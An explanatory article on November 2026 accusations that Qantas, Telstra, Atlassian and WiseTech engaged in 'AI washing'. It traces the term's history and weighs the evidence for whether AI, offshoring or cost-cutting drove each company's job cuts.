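# Australian companies accused of "AI washing" job cuts and offshoring

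## What is "AI washing", and who made the accusation in November 2026?

AI washing is the practice of blaming job cuts on artificial intelligence (AI) when the main cause is something else, such as cost-cutting or moving work to another country. In November 2026, Australian unions, a Greens senator and a business-school professor accused some of the country's largest companies of it. They were responding to a deal with the consulting firm Accenture that Qantas, the national airline, announced on 10 November. The deal would affect about 850 corporate roles and send most of the work to India.

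Two days later, Jose and Chen (2026) compiled the accusations for the news agency Reuters in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*. The timing was awkward for the government, with unemployment at a five-year high and interest rates rising.

The accusations varied in strength. The Australian Services Union (ASU), which represents the Qantas office staff, made the bluntest, accusing the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Its assistant national secretary, Scott Cowen, expected more such cuts if other companies copied the tactic. Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation, spoke only of "the risk of companies using AI simply as a cover", and asked for transparency and genuine consultation "from Qantas to the big banks". Senator Barbara Pocock of the Greens said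 she was concerned that big companies were using AI as an excuse. Uri Gal of the University of Sydney Business School, the only academic Jose and Chen quote, thought the Qantas decision looked like conventional outsourcing and advised caution about accepting AI as the main explanation.

The ASU has members to protect, and it has opposed Qantas cuts on different grounds. In February 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Qantas faces union backlash following allegations of AI replacing terminated staff* (2026), the airline cut 30 roles in Sydney to simplify its management structure, and the union objected that AI was going to replace those workers. By November, it was objecting to different cuts because AI was not replacing anyone, so both complaints could be right. Cowen had already warned Qantas earlier in the year against using AI as a "high-tech smokescreen" for cutting jobs, in remarks carried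 by the trade publication HR Leader.

Not every company in the Reuters report had blamed AI for its job cuts. Qantas had, with its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, pointing to the "unprecedented" pace of the technology, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The software companies WiseTech and Atlassian had also cut jobs during the year. Jose and Chen write that both attributed the losses to AI, while Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*, writes more mildly that they cited AI as "a factor". Telstra, the telecommunications company, is in the report because it cut jobs from an AI joint venture with Accenture and some of the work went to India, not because it said AI had taken over the work.

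Jose and Chen also mention unnamed firms that shrank at home while growing in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, but did not explicitly mention AI in their announcements. A company that never gave AI as its reason may deserve criticism for sending work abroad, but it's hard to see how it could be guilty of AI washing.

Qantas told Reuters that it would keep consulting the unions and was looking for "redeployment opportunities". It did not respond to the AI-washing accusation. Atlassian, WiseTech and Telstra did not immediately reply.

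### From exaggerated products to explanations of layoffs

The term "AI washing" predates the argument about jobs. In a Sydney press release of July 2017, the technology research firm Gartner (2017) criticised software vendors for "AI washing", or labelling their products as AI too freely. It modelled the term on greenwashing, where companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

Regulators acted against AI washing when investors' money was at stake. On 18 March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had advertised an AI that learned from clients' data and could predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated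 AI financial advisor". Delphia paid US$225,000 and Global Predictions paid US$175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

Lawyers remember these as the first AI-washing cases, but Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) describes them more exactly as the SEC's first explicitly AI-related actions against investment advisers. Six weeks earlier, the SEC (2024) had announced a fraud settlement with Brian Sewell, who ran an online cryptocurrency course and told students that his hedge fund would use AI to generate returns.

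The complaint that companies were using AI as an excuse for layoffs came later, and at first it wasn't called AI washing. In *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse*, O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press in July 2025 that technology companies were citing AI while trying to look efficient to Wall Street. The market research firm Forrester then applied the existing term to these layoffs. Its *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, with the jobs coming back "offshore or at lower wages". A later Forrester forecast, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, defined AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation".

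The New York Times covered the practice on 31 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks 'AI Washing' Worries*. In February, Sam Altman, chief executive of the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told an Indian broadcaster that some companies blame AI for "layoffs that they would otherwise do", and that AI is really displacing some other workers (Fortune, 2026). Altman sells the technology and had little to gain from making the first claim.

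The phrase was in use for job cuts in Australia by 15 March, when a newspaper column used it in its title. QOSHE's *Are bots coming for tech jobs, or is it ‘AI-washing’?* (2026) also covered the Commonwealth Bank's reversal of call-centre cuts the year before.

The older meaning is still in use. *Operational AI Washing* (King, Coleman and Janvier, 2026), written by three lawyers who advise companies, separates "product AI washing", which is about what a company sells, from "operational AI washing", which is about how it explains decisions such as layoffs. It adds that no US federal court had yet ruled decisively on the operational kind. A company can face questions about both. *Contentious AI*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, says class-action lawyers are looking into whether software companies overstated their own AI tools, and cites a newspaper article with Atlassian in its headline.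 That inquiry is about Atlassian's products, whereas the November accusation was about its layoffs, so evidence for one would not settle the other.

### Redundancy, outsourcing and offshoring

Much of the Australian argument depends on three words that people often use interchangeably. If a Sydney insurer hands the work of its ten payroll clerks to a contractor in Melbourne, that is outsourcing, because another company now does the work. If it moves the work to its own office in Manila, that is offshoring, because people in another country now do the work, but for the same company. Hiring a contractor in Manila is both, and so is the part of the Qantas deal that sends work to Accenture's staff in India.

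Redundancy is the Australian term for ending someone's employment because the employer no longer needs anyone to do that job. If the insurer outsources its payroll but finds all ten clerks other jobs, it hasn't made anyone redundant. An accusation of AI washing is about the reason for a decision, which none of the three terms describes.

### Five ways AI can relate to a job cut

The same insurer can show how many different things "because of AI" might mean.

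| AI's part in the cut | What happens at the insurer | Is it AI washing? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Software already runs the payroll, so the insurer lets the clerks go. | No |
| Anticipated replacement | The insurer lets the clerks go now because it expects software to run the payroll next year. | Disputed |
| Easier relocation | AI tools allow a less experienced team in Manila to do what once took the Sydney clerks. | Disputed |
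| Paying for AI | The insurer cuts the clerks to free money for AI engineers in another department. | Disputed |
| Label only | Sales fall, the insurer cuts the clerks to save their wages, and its managers tell the press that AI is the reason. | Yes |

The top and bottom rows are clear cases. A company has told the truth if the software does the work, and the accusation fits if AI had nothing to do with the decision. In January 2026, economists at Oxford Economics suspected something like the second case in the United States. They thought some firms were presenting layoffs as good news when the cause was, for instance, past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026).

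Anticipated replacement is probably the most disputed case, and there is good reason to think it is common. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) draws on a survey of executives which suggests that companies are cutting staff because of what AI might do in the near future. Forrester's definition includes many of these cuts because it refers to "future AI implementation". In a separate article, Fortune (2026) interprets Forrester's term as covering both vague references to AI and cuts that come too early. That seems too broad, because an employer that sincerely expects the software to arrive, and says it hasn't arrived yet, has given its real reason, even if the expectation turns out to be foolish. But outsiders can't check that expectation when the cuts are announced, so it is also a convenient cover for other reasons.

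When a company moves jobs overseas, AI may play a real part while lower wages account for most of the savings. Whether the accusation fits then depends on which was the main cause, and the company itself may not have worked that out.

Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI. *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs* (Small, 2026) reports that Pinterest, the image-sharing company, said it would cut 15% of its workforce to shift resources to AI-focused roles. AI is part of the reason for those cuts, but people who hear "AI layoffs" will probably assume that a machine now does the departed workers' jobs.

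Altman's phrase about layoffs that companies "would otherwise do" suggests a test for all three disputed cases: would the company have made the same cut at about the same time if the AI had not existed? If so, the accusation is fair, but that doesn't prove anyone lied, since managers can believe a flattering explanation of their own decisions. Words such as "launder" and "cover" require more proof because they allege intent.

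### What evidence would tell them apart

The clearest evidence of whether AI replaced employees is who does their work after they leave. If a team in another country does it, AI has not yet replaced them, which is Gal's main doubt about Qantas. Even then, the company may expect to automate the work later, or AI tools may have made the move practical. If no person does the work any more, that doesn't prove AI replaced the employees either, because the company may have dropped a service, lost customers or removed a layer of management. To prove it, the company would have to show that the work still gets done and that software is doing it.

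J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, and colleagues have been asking companies that announce AI layoffs whether they have a mature AI system running at scale that can fill the roles. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," Gownder says in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. This round figure seems to be a rule of thumb rather than a count, and it isn't evidence about any particular Australian employer, but the question is the right one to ask.

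Even when an AI system works, it may explain only part of a job cut. King and colleagues describe Klarna, a payments company that announced in early 2024 that its AI chatbot was handling the workload of 700 customer service agents. Its headcount fell from about 5,000 to 3,000. By the company's own numbers, the chatbot could account for little more than a third of that fall. In mid-2025 the chief executive admitted that the company had "gone too far" in replacing customer-facing staff, and it began rehiring selectively.

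A company's statements to its staff and investors can also be revealing, particularly where they differ. King and colleagues advise companies to expect aggrieved shareholders' lawyers to look for AI spending that matches the company's claims, and for board minutes that discuss it. If the board approved a job cut to save cash but the company attributed it to technology in its press release, the board papers are strong evidence of AI washing. Outsiders rarely see such papers, so unions usually have to rely on what managers told employees.

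The ASU says Qantas staff were assured in August that there was "no plan to offshore any Australian jobs". In Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’: Union slams Qantas HQ outsourcing plans* (2026), the union demands an honest explanation of what changed. Plans can change in three months without anyone having lied. But if AI is the reason, Qantas should be able to name the system and explain what it can do in November that it could not do in August.

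## What did Qantas announce, and was AI replacing the workers?

When Qantas announced the Accenture deal, it said that automation and AI would come after the work had moved, so AI was not yet replacing the workers. It is harder to say whether AI was a real reason for the deal, because Qantas also had ordinary reasons to save money and has published little about what it expects the technology to do.

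### Project iQ

The plan leaked three months before the announcement. At the start of August, the Australian Financial Review reported that Qantas was in "advanced discussions" with Accenture over a programme called Project iQ, which could send up to 1,000 marketing, finance, human resources and other back-office roles to India. Qantas told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's publication, that the discussions were at an early stage.

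Newell wrote in *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin* that the project was meant to cut costs and bring more AI into the airline, but named no source for these aims. Rachel Yangoyan, the chief technology, AI and transformation officer, launched the project. If Newell's description is right, Qantas planned from the beginning to both save money and adopt AI, which fits neither the airline's later emphasis on technology nor the union's claim that AI was an excuse.

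*Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation* (Nelson, 2026) contains the airline's fullest reply. A spokesperson confirmed the talks but said that the two companies had not signed anything and that Qantas had yet to decide. The spokesperson added that Qantas had hired thousands of pilots, cabin crew, engineers and other operational staff in the past few years and would hire thousands more. Information Age called the reply a denial, but in the words it quoted, the spokesperson denied only that Qantas had decided anything and did not commit the airline to keeping the jobs in Australia.

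The ASU claimed to have heard a firmer assurance, and Cowen treated being told there was no plan to offshore any jobs as a commitment. But the union also called on Qantas to rule out offshoring, which it would hardly have needed to do if it already had a firm promise.

After the announcement, Qantas and the union disagreed about what the airline had told the union. Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), which draws mostly on other outlets' reports, quotes Qantas as saying it had "never given assurances to the union that some jobs wouldn't move offshore". It also quotes Cowen as saying that Qantas had told the union it had no plan to offshore 1,000 jobs. This claim is weaker than the one he made in August, and a deal for 850 jobs would not contradict it. But on the day of the announcement Cowen was still making the stronger claim, that Qantas had spoken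 of no plan to offshore "any jobs".

The public evidence for the assurance is the union's account. Even if Cowen's stronger version is accurate, a company can truthfully say it has no plan while it is negotiating one. Staff who heard that in August would still have good reason to feel misled in November.

### The announcement of 10 November

Qantas announced the outsourcing deal in an email to staff and a public statement on the same day. The deal would affect around 850 roles, which Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) puts at about 3% of the group's 28,000 Australian staff. The cuts fall on a few departments at the headquarters in Mascot, Sydney, starting with finance, procurement, marketing and "people", the airline's name for human resources. Pilots and flight attendants are unlikely to lose their jobs under the deal, according to The New Daily.

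Qantas expects the first changes to be in place by mid-2027, and Xinhua and Information Age report the same timing. Gulf News' *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace with AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, instead says the cuts will begin then. Finance staff might therefore be out of a job by mid-2027 or only starting to leave. The 850 job cuts will be spread over several years, according to Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026).

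Most headlines reported "affected" roles as lost jobs. *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), a report from the Australian news agency AAP published in The Queenslander, opens by rounding the number up to "nearly 1000". Qantas said it had not yet decided what would happen to individual employees and would consult them and their unions first. Some may move to other jobs in the group, so the number of redundancies could be well below 850.

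Qantas's public statement said that services would move to Accenture first and that automation and AI would follow. As Novaknown quotes it from the trade publication Mediaweek, the services that move to Accenture will be "delivered mostly by its teams in India and some in Australia" and will then "in time be transformed further with automation and AI". Xinhua and Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) paraphrase the statement in the same order. Qantas gave no date for the further automation and use of AI.

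The word "further" implies that the handover will change how people do the work. Hudson told staff that Qantas and Accenture would together redesign and simplify the airline's corporate functions. Qantas also wanted to "simplify" those functions and "reduce duplication", according to an internal memo seen by the trade magazine Australian Aviation (*Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture*, 2026).

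Simplifying can remove a job without AI or anyone in India taking it over. For example, if two departments each employ someone to check the same suppliers' details, Qantas could decide that one check is enough and cut one of the jobs. Some of the 850 roles may be like this, but Qantas hasn't said how many.

### Why Qantas says it needs Accenture

Hudson's case starts with Qantas's more than 1,000 legacy applications, ageing programs that the company still needs for its daily work. Hudson told employees that these programs accumulated over several decades, were not designed to work together and have become harder to maintain, according to Prokerala's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026). The airline already spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology.

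The rest of the argument is about AI and AI skills. Hudson wrote that leading organisations were using technology and AI to "completely transform how they work", and that standing still was "not an option". Qantas did not have enough people with data and AI skills and could not hire them fast enough. Accenture has such people, has done similar work for other airlines, and will invest in Qantas's data platforms at the start of the contract.

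This account of a technology problem is believable. An AI system that approves invoices needs the order, the delivery record and the supplier's contract, and it won't work well if those are in three programs that can't exchange data. But the account is also strong evidence that AI had not already taken over the work. If Qantas has yet to repair the systems that AI would depend on, people are presumably still doing most of what those systems can't.

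Novaknown objects that Hudson has given a reason to buy AI expertise but not to move the procurement desk to India. The objection is mostly right. There is some advantage in having one company both rebuild the invoicing software and process the invoices, since it can change the program and the procedure together. But Accenture could do that from Sydney, and some of the work will stay in Australia anyway. Lower wages are the obvious reason to do most of it in India, but Hudson's public reasons were about technology and efficiency.

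In May, six months before the announcement, Hudson told an investor conference held by the bank Macquarie that it was wrong to think about AI's value only in terms of "headcount reduction", according to Novaknown. She played down job cuts as a reason for using AI but didn't rule them out, so the remark doesn't contradict the November decision.

Hudson also said Qantas would offer the affected workers retraining and, "where possible", redeployment, including to new roles in Australia. The operational jobs that the airline often mentions would suit few of them, since someone who negotiates supply contracts can't easily become a pilot or an aircraft engineer.

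Qantas's Adelaide centre is a better match for the AI part of the story, but probably not for most of the employees. Qantas announced the Product Innovation Centre in November 2025, a year before the Accenture deal (50SkyShades, *Qantas invests in Adelaide as home for new innovation centre*, 2025). iTnews' *Qantas builds digital and AI centre in Adelaide* (2025) reported that the airline expected it to house more than 420 technology roles over three years, for product managers, designers, software engineers and specialists in data and AI. The centre was due to open in March 2026, but in August Qantas said it would open the following month.

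Qantas had planned these jobs long before it announced the cuts, so they shouldn't count as compensation for the jobs lost. They are also in another state and require different skills. The centre does support Qantas in one respect, because it suggests that the airline's interest in AI wasn't invented for the November announcement. But Qantas also said the centre would bring "critical innovation capability in-house". Although it may have found hiring slow, Qantas expected to fill 420 technology jobs itself, so it evidently didn't think that every kind of AI work had to go to a contractor.

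### Profit, fuel and the share price

Qantas was making large profits when it announced the deal, though smaller than the year before. Its statutory profit after tax for the 2025–26 financial year was A$1.29 billion, down 19.7%, according to Xinhua. Underlying profit before tax, which leaves out items the company regards as unusual, fell 13.8% to A$2.1 billion. Revenue rose 7.1% to A$25.5 billion.

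The main problem was the price of jet fuel, which the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up. The New Daily reports that the airline's fuel bill was A$610 million over budget and cut its annual profit by A$420 million. Underlying profit fell by less than that, about A$340 million on the published figures, so it would probably have risen without the extra fuel cost.

Fuel was still expensive in November. Qantas had cancelled a planned A$150 million share buyback and expected to pay A$3.8 billion for fuel in the first half of the new financial year. On the Friday before the announcement, it said it would keep adjusting fares and flights in response to fuel costs. It was also paying for what it calls the largest fleet renewal in its history, with up to 31 aircraft due to arrive during the year. In its results release, Qantas (2026) promised customers new direct flights to Las Vegas and a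 reopened business lounge in Sydney. Hudson linked the savings to this spending in her email, saying the changes were about "becoming more efficient" so that the airline could keep investing.

This gives Qantas a motive for the deal that would exist without AI, though it doesn't prove that saving money was the main reason. The size of the saving is uncertain. As an illustration using assumed figures, if each of the 850 roles costs Qantas A$150,000 a year, including overheads, and Accenture does the same work for half as much, Qantas would save about A$64 million a year before the costs of redundancy and moving the work. That would be about 3% of underlying profit before tax, but it would cover only a small part of the extra fuel bill.

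Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on the day, according to Novaknown, which cites the financial site Investing.com. The job cuts may have lifted the shares, but so may a fall in oil prices that day, since Qantas has a half-year fuel bill of A$3.8 billion. The rise therefore doesn't show how investors judged the cuts, or whether they expected the savings to come from AI or from lower wages.

### The union's objections

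The ASU calls AI an excuse and argues that Qantas should invest in the technology in Australia. Angus McFarland, the union's New South Wales secretary, called the decision "absolutely outrageous" and said Australia would lose skills as well as jobs.

The union's best evidence is the airline's own statement that Accenture's employees will do the work. The union also has an earlier reason to distrust Qantas. *Qantas in the High Court*, by the law firm Corrs, explains that the High Court in 2023 upheld a ruling that the airline had broken the law when it outsourced its ground handling. That ruling is a reason to check the airline's explanations carefully, but it can't show why Qantas signed a different contract in 2026.

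On the day of the announcement, Cowen also said that AI was having "a huge impact on workers across the country" and that Qantas's long-serving staff should not bear "the cost of technology change". This sounds like a complaint about jobs lost to technology. Cowen may believe that AI is a threat in general but an excuse in this case. If so, the union would need to say how much of this deal it thinks is about technology.

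The union's immediate aims didn't depend on the answer. Cowen wanted to keep as many of the jobs as possible in Australia and to give every affected worker "a real choice about their future at the airline". The union arranged to meet its Qantas members on 10 November. When Duneja reviewed the dispute three days later, the number was still 850.

### What Qantas left unanswered

The details Qantas gave about the deal caused alarm, but they were too few for anyone to test the airline's explanation. The table lists the main questions and the answers available in the first two days.

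| Question | Answer from Qantas |
|---|---|
| How many roles will the deal affect? | About 850, over several years |
| How many people will become redundant? | No figure; Qantas will redeploy people "where possible" |
| How much of the work will go to India? | Most of it; no number of roles |
| How many roles will software take over? | No figure |
| When will automation and AI follow? | "In time" |
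| How much will Qantas save? | No figure |
| What is the contract worth? | No figure |
| How much will Accenture invest in data platforms? | No figure |

Some of the gaps in what Qantas disclosed are understandable. Announcing the number of redundancies before consulting staff would make the consultation look pointless, and companies often keep contract prices confidential. Qantas has less excuse for not estimating publicly how many roles it expects software to take over. If AI was central to the decision, someone at Qantas or Accenture presumably made such an estimate, and publishing it as a range would not have determined whether any particular worker lost their job.

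### Which explanation fits the facts

"Replaced by AI" does not accurately describe what is happening to the 850 Qantas roles. Qantas has not identified an AI system that does the work, and by its own account most of the work is going to people in India.

Anticipated replacement fits part of the plan. Qantas says it expects automation and AI to transform the work later, and a column in the Australian Financial Review described the deal as offshoring first and automation second. But the Sydney employees will go when the work is offshored, so the jobs AI later replaces may be in India. The expectation could still have influenced Qantas, for instance by making it reluctant to rebuild its own finance team for work it thought would soon need fewer people, though the airline hasn't said so.

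Less evidence supports the idea that AI made the work easier to relocate. Hudson did not say that new tools had allowed a team in India to take over, and her description of more than 1,000 badly connected applications suggests that a handover would be difficult. Companies were also making similar moves without mentioning AI. In August the supermarket chain Coles expanded its own deal with Accenture and moved several hundred roles in marketing, finance, human resources and technology, mostly to India. Novaknown reports that Coles said only that it needed to maintain its "cost leadership". By contrast, AI was central to the description of Telstra's venture with Accenture.

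Qantas might also be cutting jobs partly to pay for AI. Hudson linked efficiency to future investment, and Accenture's spending on data platforms is part of the same deal as its contract to run the back office. Accenture will presumably want to earn that money back, and it could do so partly by using cheaper labour in India. AI would then be part of the deal even though it was doing none of the work. But without the amounts, it's impossible to tell whether the investment is a large part of the deal or a small inducement to sign it.

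The Adelaide centre, the old systems and the planned automation count against the strongest version of the accusation that AI was only a label, since Qantas appears to have real plans for the technology. The published facts best support a transfer of work to cheaper staff, with the expectation that AI would replace workers as a second, much vaguer reason. The Coles deal makes it plausible that Qantas would have done much the same without AI, though Coles may have had a more urgent need to cut costs.

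The contract could settle some of this. If it commits Accenture to automating particular tasks by particular dates, and lowers the price as the work needs fewer people, AI was part of what Qantas bought. If nearly all the savings come from wages being lower in India than in Sydney, the union's charge is much closer to the truth.

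## What did Telstra, Atlassian and WiseTech attribute to AI?

Only WiseTech said that AI now allows it to do the same work with far fewer people. Atlassian said it was cutting jobs partly to pay for AI. Telstra denied that AI was replacing anyone, although some of its cuts were in a joint venture that exists to build AI.

### Telstra's venture with Accenture

Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, announced a seven-year, A$700 million joint venture with Accenture in January 2025, almost two years before Qantas made its own deal with Accenture. Accenture owned 60% of the venture and Telstra 40%, and it began work that April. Croft (2026), in *Telstra, Accenture to cut 209 jobs for data and AI venture*, says it was meant to build AI tools, improve staff skills and modernise Telstra's AI and data platforms. Telstra was particularly interested in "agentic AI", software that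 carries out a series of steps by itself. For example, it could read a customer's fault report, test the line and book a technician.

Many of the venture's employees were therefore building AI, so losing their jobs does not mean AI replaced them. But in May 2025 Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told investors that the company would probably have fewer staff by 2030, partly because of AI. Two months later Telstra announced about 550 job cuts and said AI was not the cause.

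### Telstra's cuts in 2026

In the second week of February 2026, Telstra told staff about two sets of proposed job cuts, one in the venture and one mainly in Telstra Enterprise, the division that serves businesses and governments. News outlets reported different totals, both defensible. Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India* put the total at more than 800, while HRD's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure* put it at up to 650.

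| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 631 | Roles outside the venture that Telstra proposed to make redundant |
| 442 | Telstra's estimate of the roles it would lose after redeploying some staff |
| 209 | Roles that Telstra and Accenture proposed to cut from the venture |
| About 650 | 442 plus 209 |
| More than 800 | 631 plus 209 |

The 442 doesn't quite match the other published numbers. Telstra planned to offset the 631 redundancies with 254 new jobs at Infosys, an Indian technology company, and ten at Telstra, which would leave 367. Telstra may have expected outsiders to fill some of the new jobs. It estimated that the two sets of cuts came to a little over 2% of its roughly 30,000 staff.

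Infosys is an Indian company, which caused more confusion. HRD wrote that Telstra would outsource hundreds of roles to India, but Information Age reported that the 254 Infosys jobs would stay in Australia, so they would be outsourced but not offshored. For the Accenture joint venture, however, Telstra said it would cut some roles because the work was no longer needed and move other work to the venture's team in India. Capital Brief's *Telstra to axe 209 roles from AI joint venture with Accenture* reported that it was unclear how many roles would move. According to Croft, the venture intended to replace only some of the 209 with overseas hires. Telstra later confirmed that about 200 jobs had gone after consultation, though some of the employees might still find other work at Telstra or Accenture.

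Telstra's spokesperson said the company had not proposed that AI replace any of the enterprise roles. The reasons it gave were that some work would move to Infosys and that it wanted to "streamline duplicated work". It said Accenture's AI experts and hub in India would help the venture carry out Telstra's AI plans more quickly, and that the changes would bring "improved cost efficiencies" over time. Telstra described AI as work for the employees in India and did not claim that it was doing the departed employees' jobs.

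In *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026), the Communication Workers Union (CWU) accuses Telstra of replacing Australian expertise with "cheaper overseas labour" under the cover of "corporate restructures". This accusation fits the jobs going to India much better than the Infosys jobs, but it is not an accusation of AI washing.

Telstra's denial is harder to accept for its international arm, which runs undersea cables and employs more than 3,000 people. Some weeks after the February cuts, it proposed to cut 128 of its own roles and 35 contractor positions, only eight of them in Australia, according to Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push*. Accenture would take over part of the work under a separate five-year deal and offer jobs to some of the technical support staff in Malaysia. Roary Stasko, who runs the division, told employees the deal was "not traditional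 outsourcing" and that fixing its slow processes internally "would take years", which is much the same case Hudson made at Qantas.

Stasko's plan was to reduce "manual steps" through "re-engineered processes, automation, analytics and AI". The spokesperson again said that Telstra was not proposing to replace any roles with AI. Both statements can be true if better procedures and older kinds of automation save most of the labour. But if AI takes over enough manual steps for the division to need fewer people, it has replaced some of them, even if it can't do any one person's whole job. Telstra hasn't published enough detail to show which is the case.

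Some reports overstate the venture's role in Telstra's job cuts. In August, Information Age wrote that the venture's rollout had led Telstra to cut thousands of positions. Telstra did cut more than 1,000 jobs in the second half of 2025, but its largest recent plan, for 2,800 redundancies, dates from 2024, before the venture existed.

### Atlassian: cutting jobs to pay for AI

Atlassian makes software for planning and documenting teamwork, including Jira and Confluence. On 11 March 2026 (12 March in Australia), its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or about 10% of its workforce. About 640 of the jobs were in North America, 480 in Australia and 250 in India, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026), and more than 900 were in software research and development. Cannon-Brookes did not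 mention moving work to another country, and the cuts in India make it less likely that Atlassian was secretly moving work there.

In the letter to staff, Cannon-Brookes wrote that the job cuts were meant to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales" (sales to large organisations) and to improve the company's finances (Atlassian, 2026). Under the heading "Is AI replacing these roles?", he wrote that Atlassian's approach "is not 'AI replaces people'", but that it "would be disingenuous to pretend AI doesn't change the mix of skills" or the number of roles needed in certain areas.

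Cannon-Brookes's main claim was that Atlassian needed money, some of it for AI. He also made a smaller claim that AI had already reduced the need for some employees, but he did not say which areas were affected or how many of the 1,600 job cuts this explained. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) describes the letter less carefully, attributing the cuts to "increased reliance" on AI. Duneja's milder phrase, "a factor", is closer to what Cannon-Brookes wrote.

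Atlassian had also been careful about attributing an earlier cut to its support staff to AI. It said the main reason was that customers needed less help, although AI in its contact form also helped them solve their own problems. "These roles are not being replaced by AI," it said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily.

Atlassian did not say how much of the eventual savings from its job cuts would go to AI, to sales or to profit. It expected to spend between US$225 million and US$236 million on severance and on reducing its office space, so the cuts would cost money before they saved any. It had, however, recently bought an AI browser company and an AI-focused platform for measuring and improving developers' productivity, according to Information Age's *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs to invest more in AI*.

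Atlassian's falling share price suggests another explanation for the job cuts. By the week of the announcement, its shares had lost more than half their value since January and were more than 84% below their 2021 peak. According to The Next Web, the company had been unprofitable since 2017, although its sales were growing quickly. Cannon-Brookes wrote that Atlassian wanted to reach sustained profitability sooner and that the bar for software companies had "gone up". Bloomberg Government's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentions an industry-wide slowdown after the pandemic.

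But AI was a large part of why the shares fell in 2026. Investors worried that customers would use AI agents instead of paying for conventional software, and Cyber Daily reports that software companies' shares slumped after the AI company Anthropic updated its Claude models. AI may therefore have led Atlassian to cut jobs by frightening its investors, without doing any of the employees' work. Without AI, Atlassian might well have kept more of its staff, at least for a while. That weakens the accusation of AI washing, but it doesn't mean that AI replaced the employees.

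Cannon-Brookes's own forecast makes it harder to believe that replacement by AI was the main reason for the job cuts. In October 2025, he said on the podcast 20VC that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, and that they would be more efficient. Five months later, the company cut hundreds of engineers. The forecast could still come true by 2030, and AI tools improved in the meantime, but Atlassian's share price also changed dramatically over those months.

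The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) favours a more charitable explanation for such cuts, that technology leaders believe AI will change how companies build software, don't yet know how, and are reorganising to take advantage of it. This fits Cannon-Brookes's statement that Atlassian's cuts were "primarily about adaptation". But the explanation is nearly impossible to disprove, since almost any reorganisation could count as preparation for an unspecified change.

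Atlassian's later results support the financial part of the letter. Atlassian's *Shareholder letter Q4 FY26*, published in August, reports quarterly revenue of US$1.8 billion, up 28% on the year before, and an operating profit equal to 12% of revenue. The shares rose more than 30%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian stock skyrockets more than 30% as cloud growth roars back* (2026). Cannon-Brookes repeated the phrase about self-funding investment in AI and sales, but gave no figure for either. The shareholder letter announces a new chief product officer but gives no headcount, so it doesn't show whether Atlassian had begun to replace the people it let go.

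### WiseTech: the end of writing code by hand

WiseTech, a Sydney company, makes software that freight companies use to manage shipping and customs. On 25 February 2026 it said it would cut about 2,000 jobs by the end of its 2027 financial year. Manekar and Thomas, reporting for Reuters, put this at about 29% of roughly 7,000 employees in 40 countries. WiseTech did not say how many of the jobs were in Australia, nor did it say that anyone elsewhere would take over the work.

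WiseTech Global's stock exchange announcement, *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), says the company will cut its product development and customer service teams by up to half, with other departments to follow. Zubin Appoo, the chief executive, said that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering" was over. He said AI was bringing efficiency gains "previously out of reach", and he expected it to make software development much more productive.

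WiseTech was therefore claiming both that AI already did some of the work and that it would do more. Spreading the cuts over about a year and a half is consistent with that claim, because the company could check that the tools worked in one team before cutting the next, although it didn't say it would.

Appoo told Reuters that some projects that once took six or seven months now took a day, and that WiseTech could introduce its customs software in a new country six or seven times faster than before, when it took up to two years. Large gains are believable because coding is one of the things current AI does best. To halve a development team without producing less, WiseTech needs each remaining person to do twice as much. Both examples are well above that, but a chief executive naturally chooses the most impressive cases. If AI speeds up a fifth of the team's work enormously and barely changes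 the rest, the company can spare about a fifth of the team, not half.

The announcement contains one broader measure of output. WiseTech made more than 6,300 improvements to its products over five years, including 1,060 in the six months to December 2025. The latest figure is over 80% higher than the average of about 580 for the earlier half-years. This is consistent with Appoo's claim, but an "improvement" can be large or small, and WiseTech also spent 28% more on research and development than a year earlier, including spending by a company it had just bought. The count therefore can't show how much each engineer produced or how much of the increase was due to AI.

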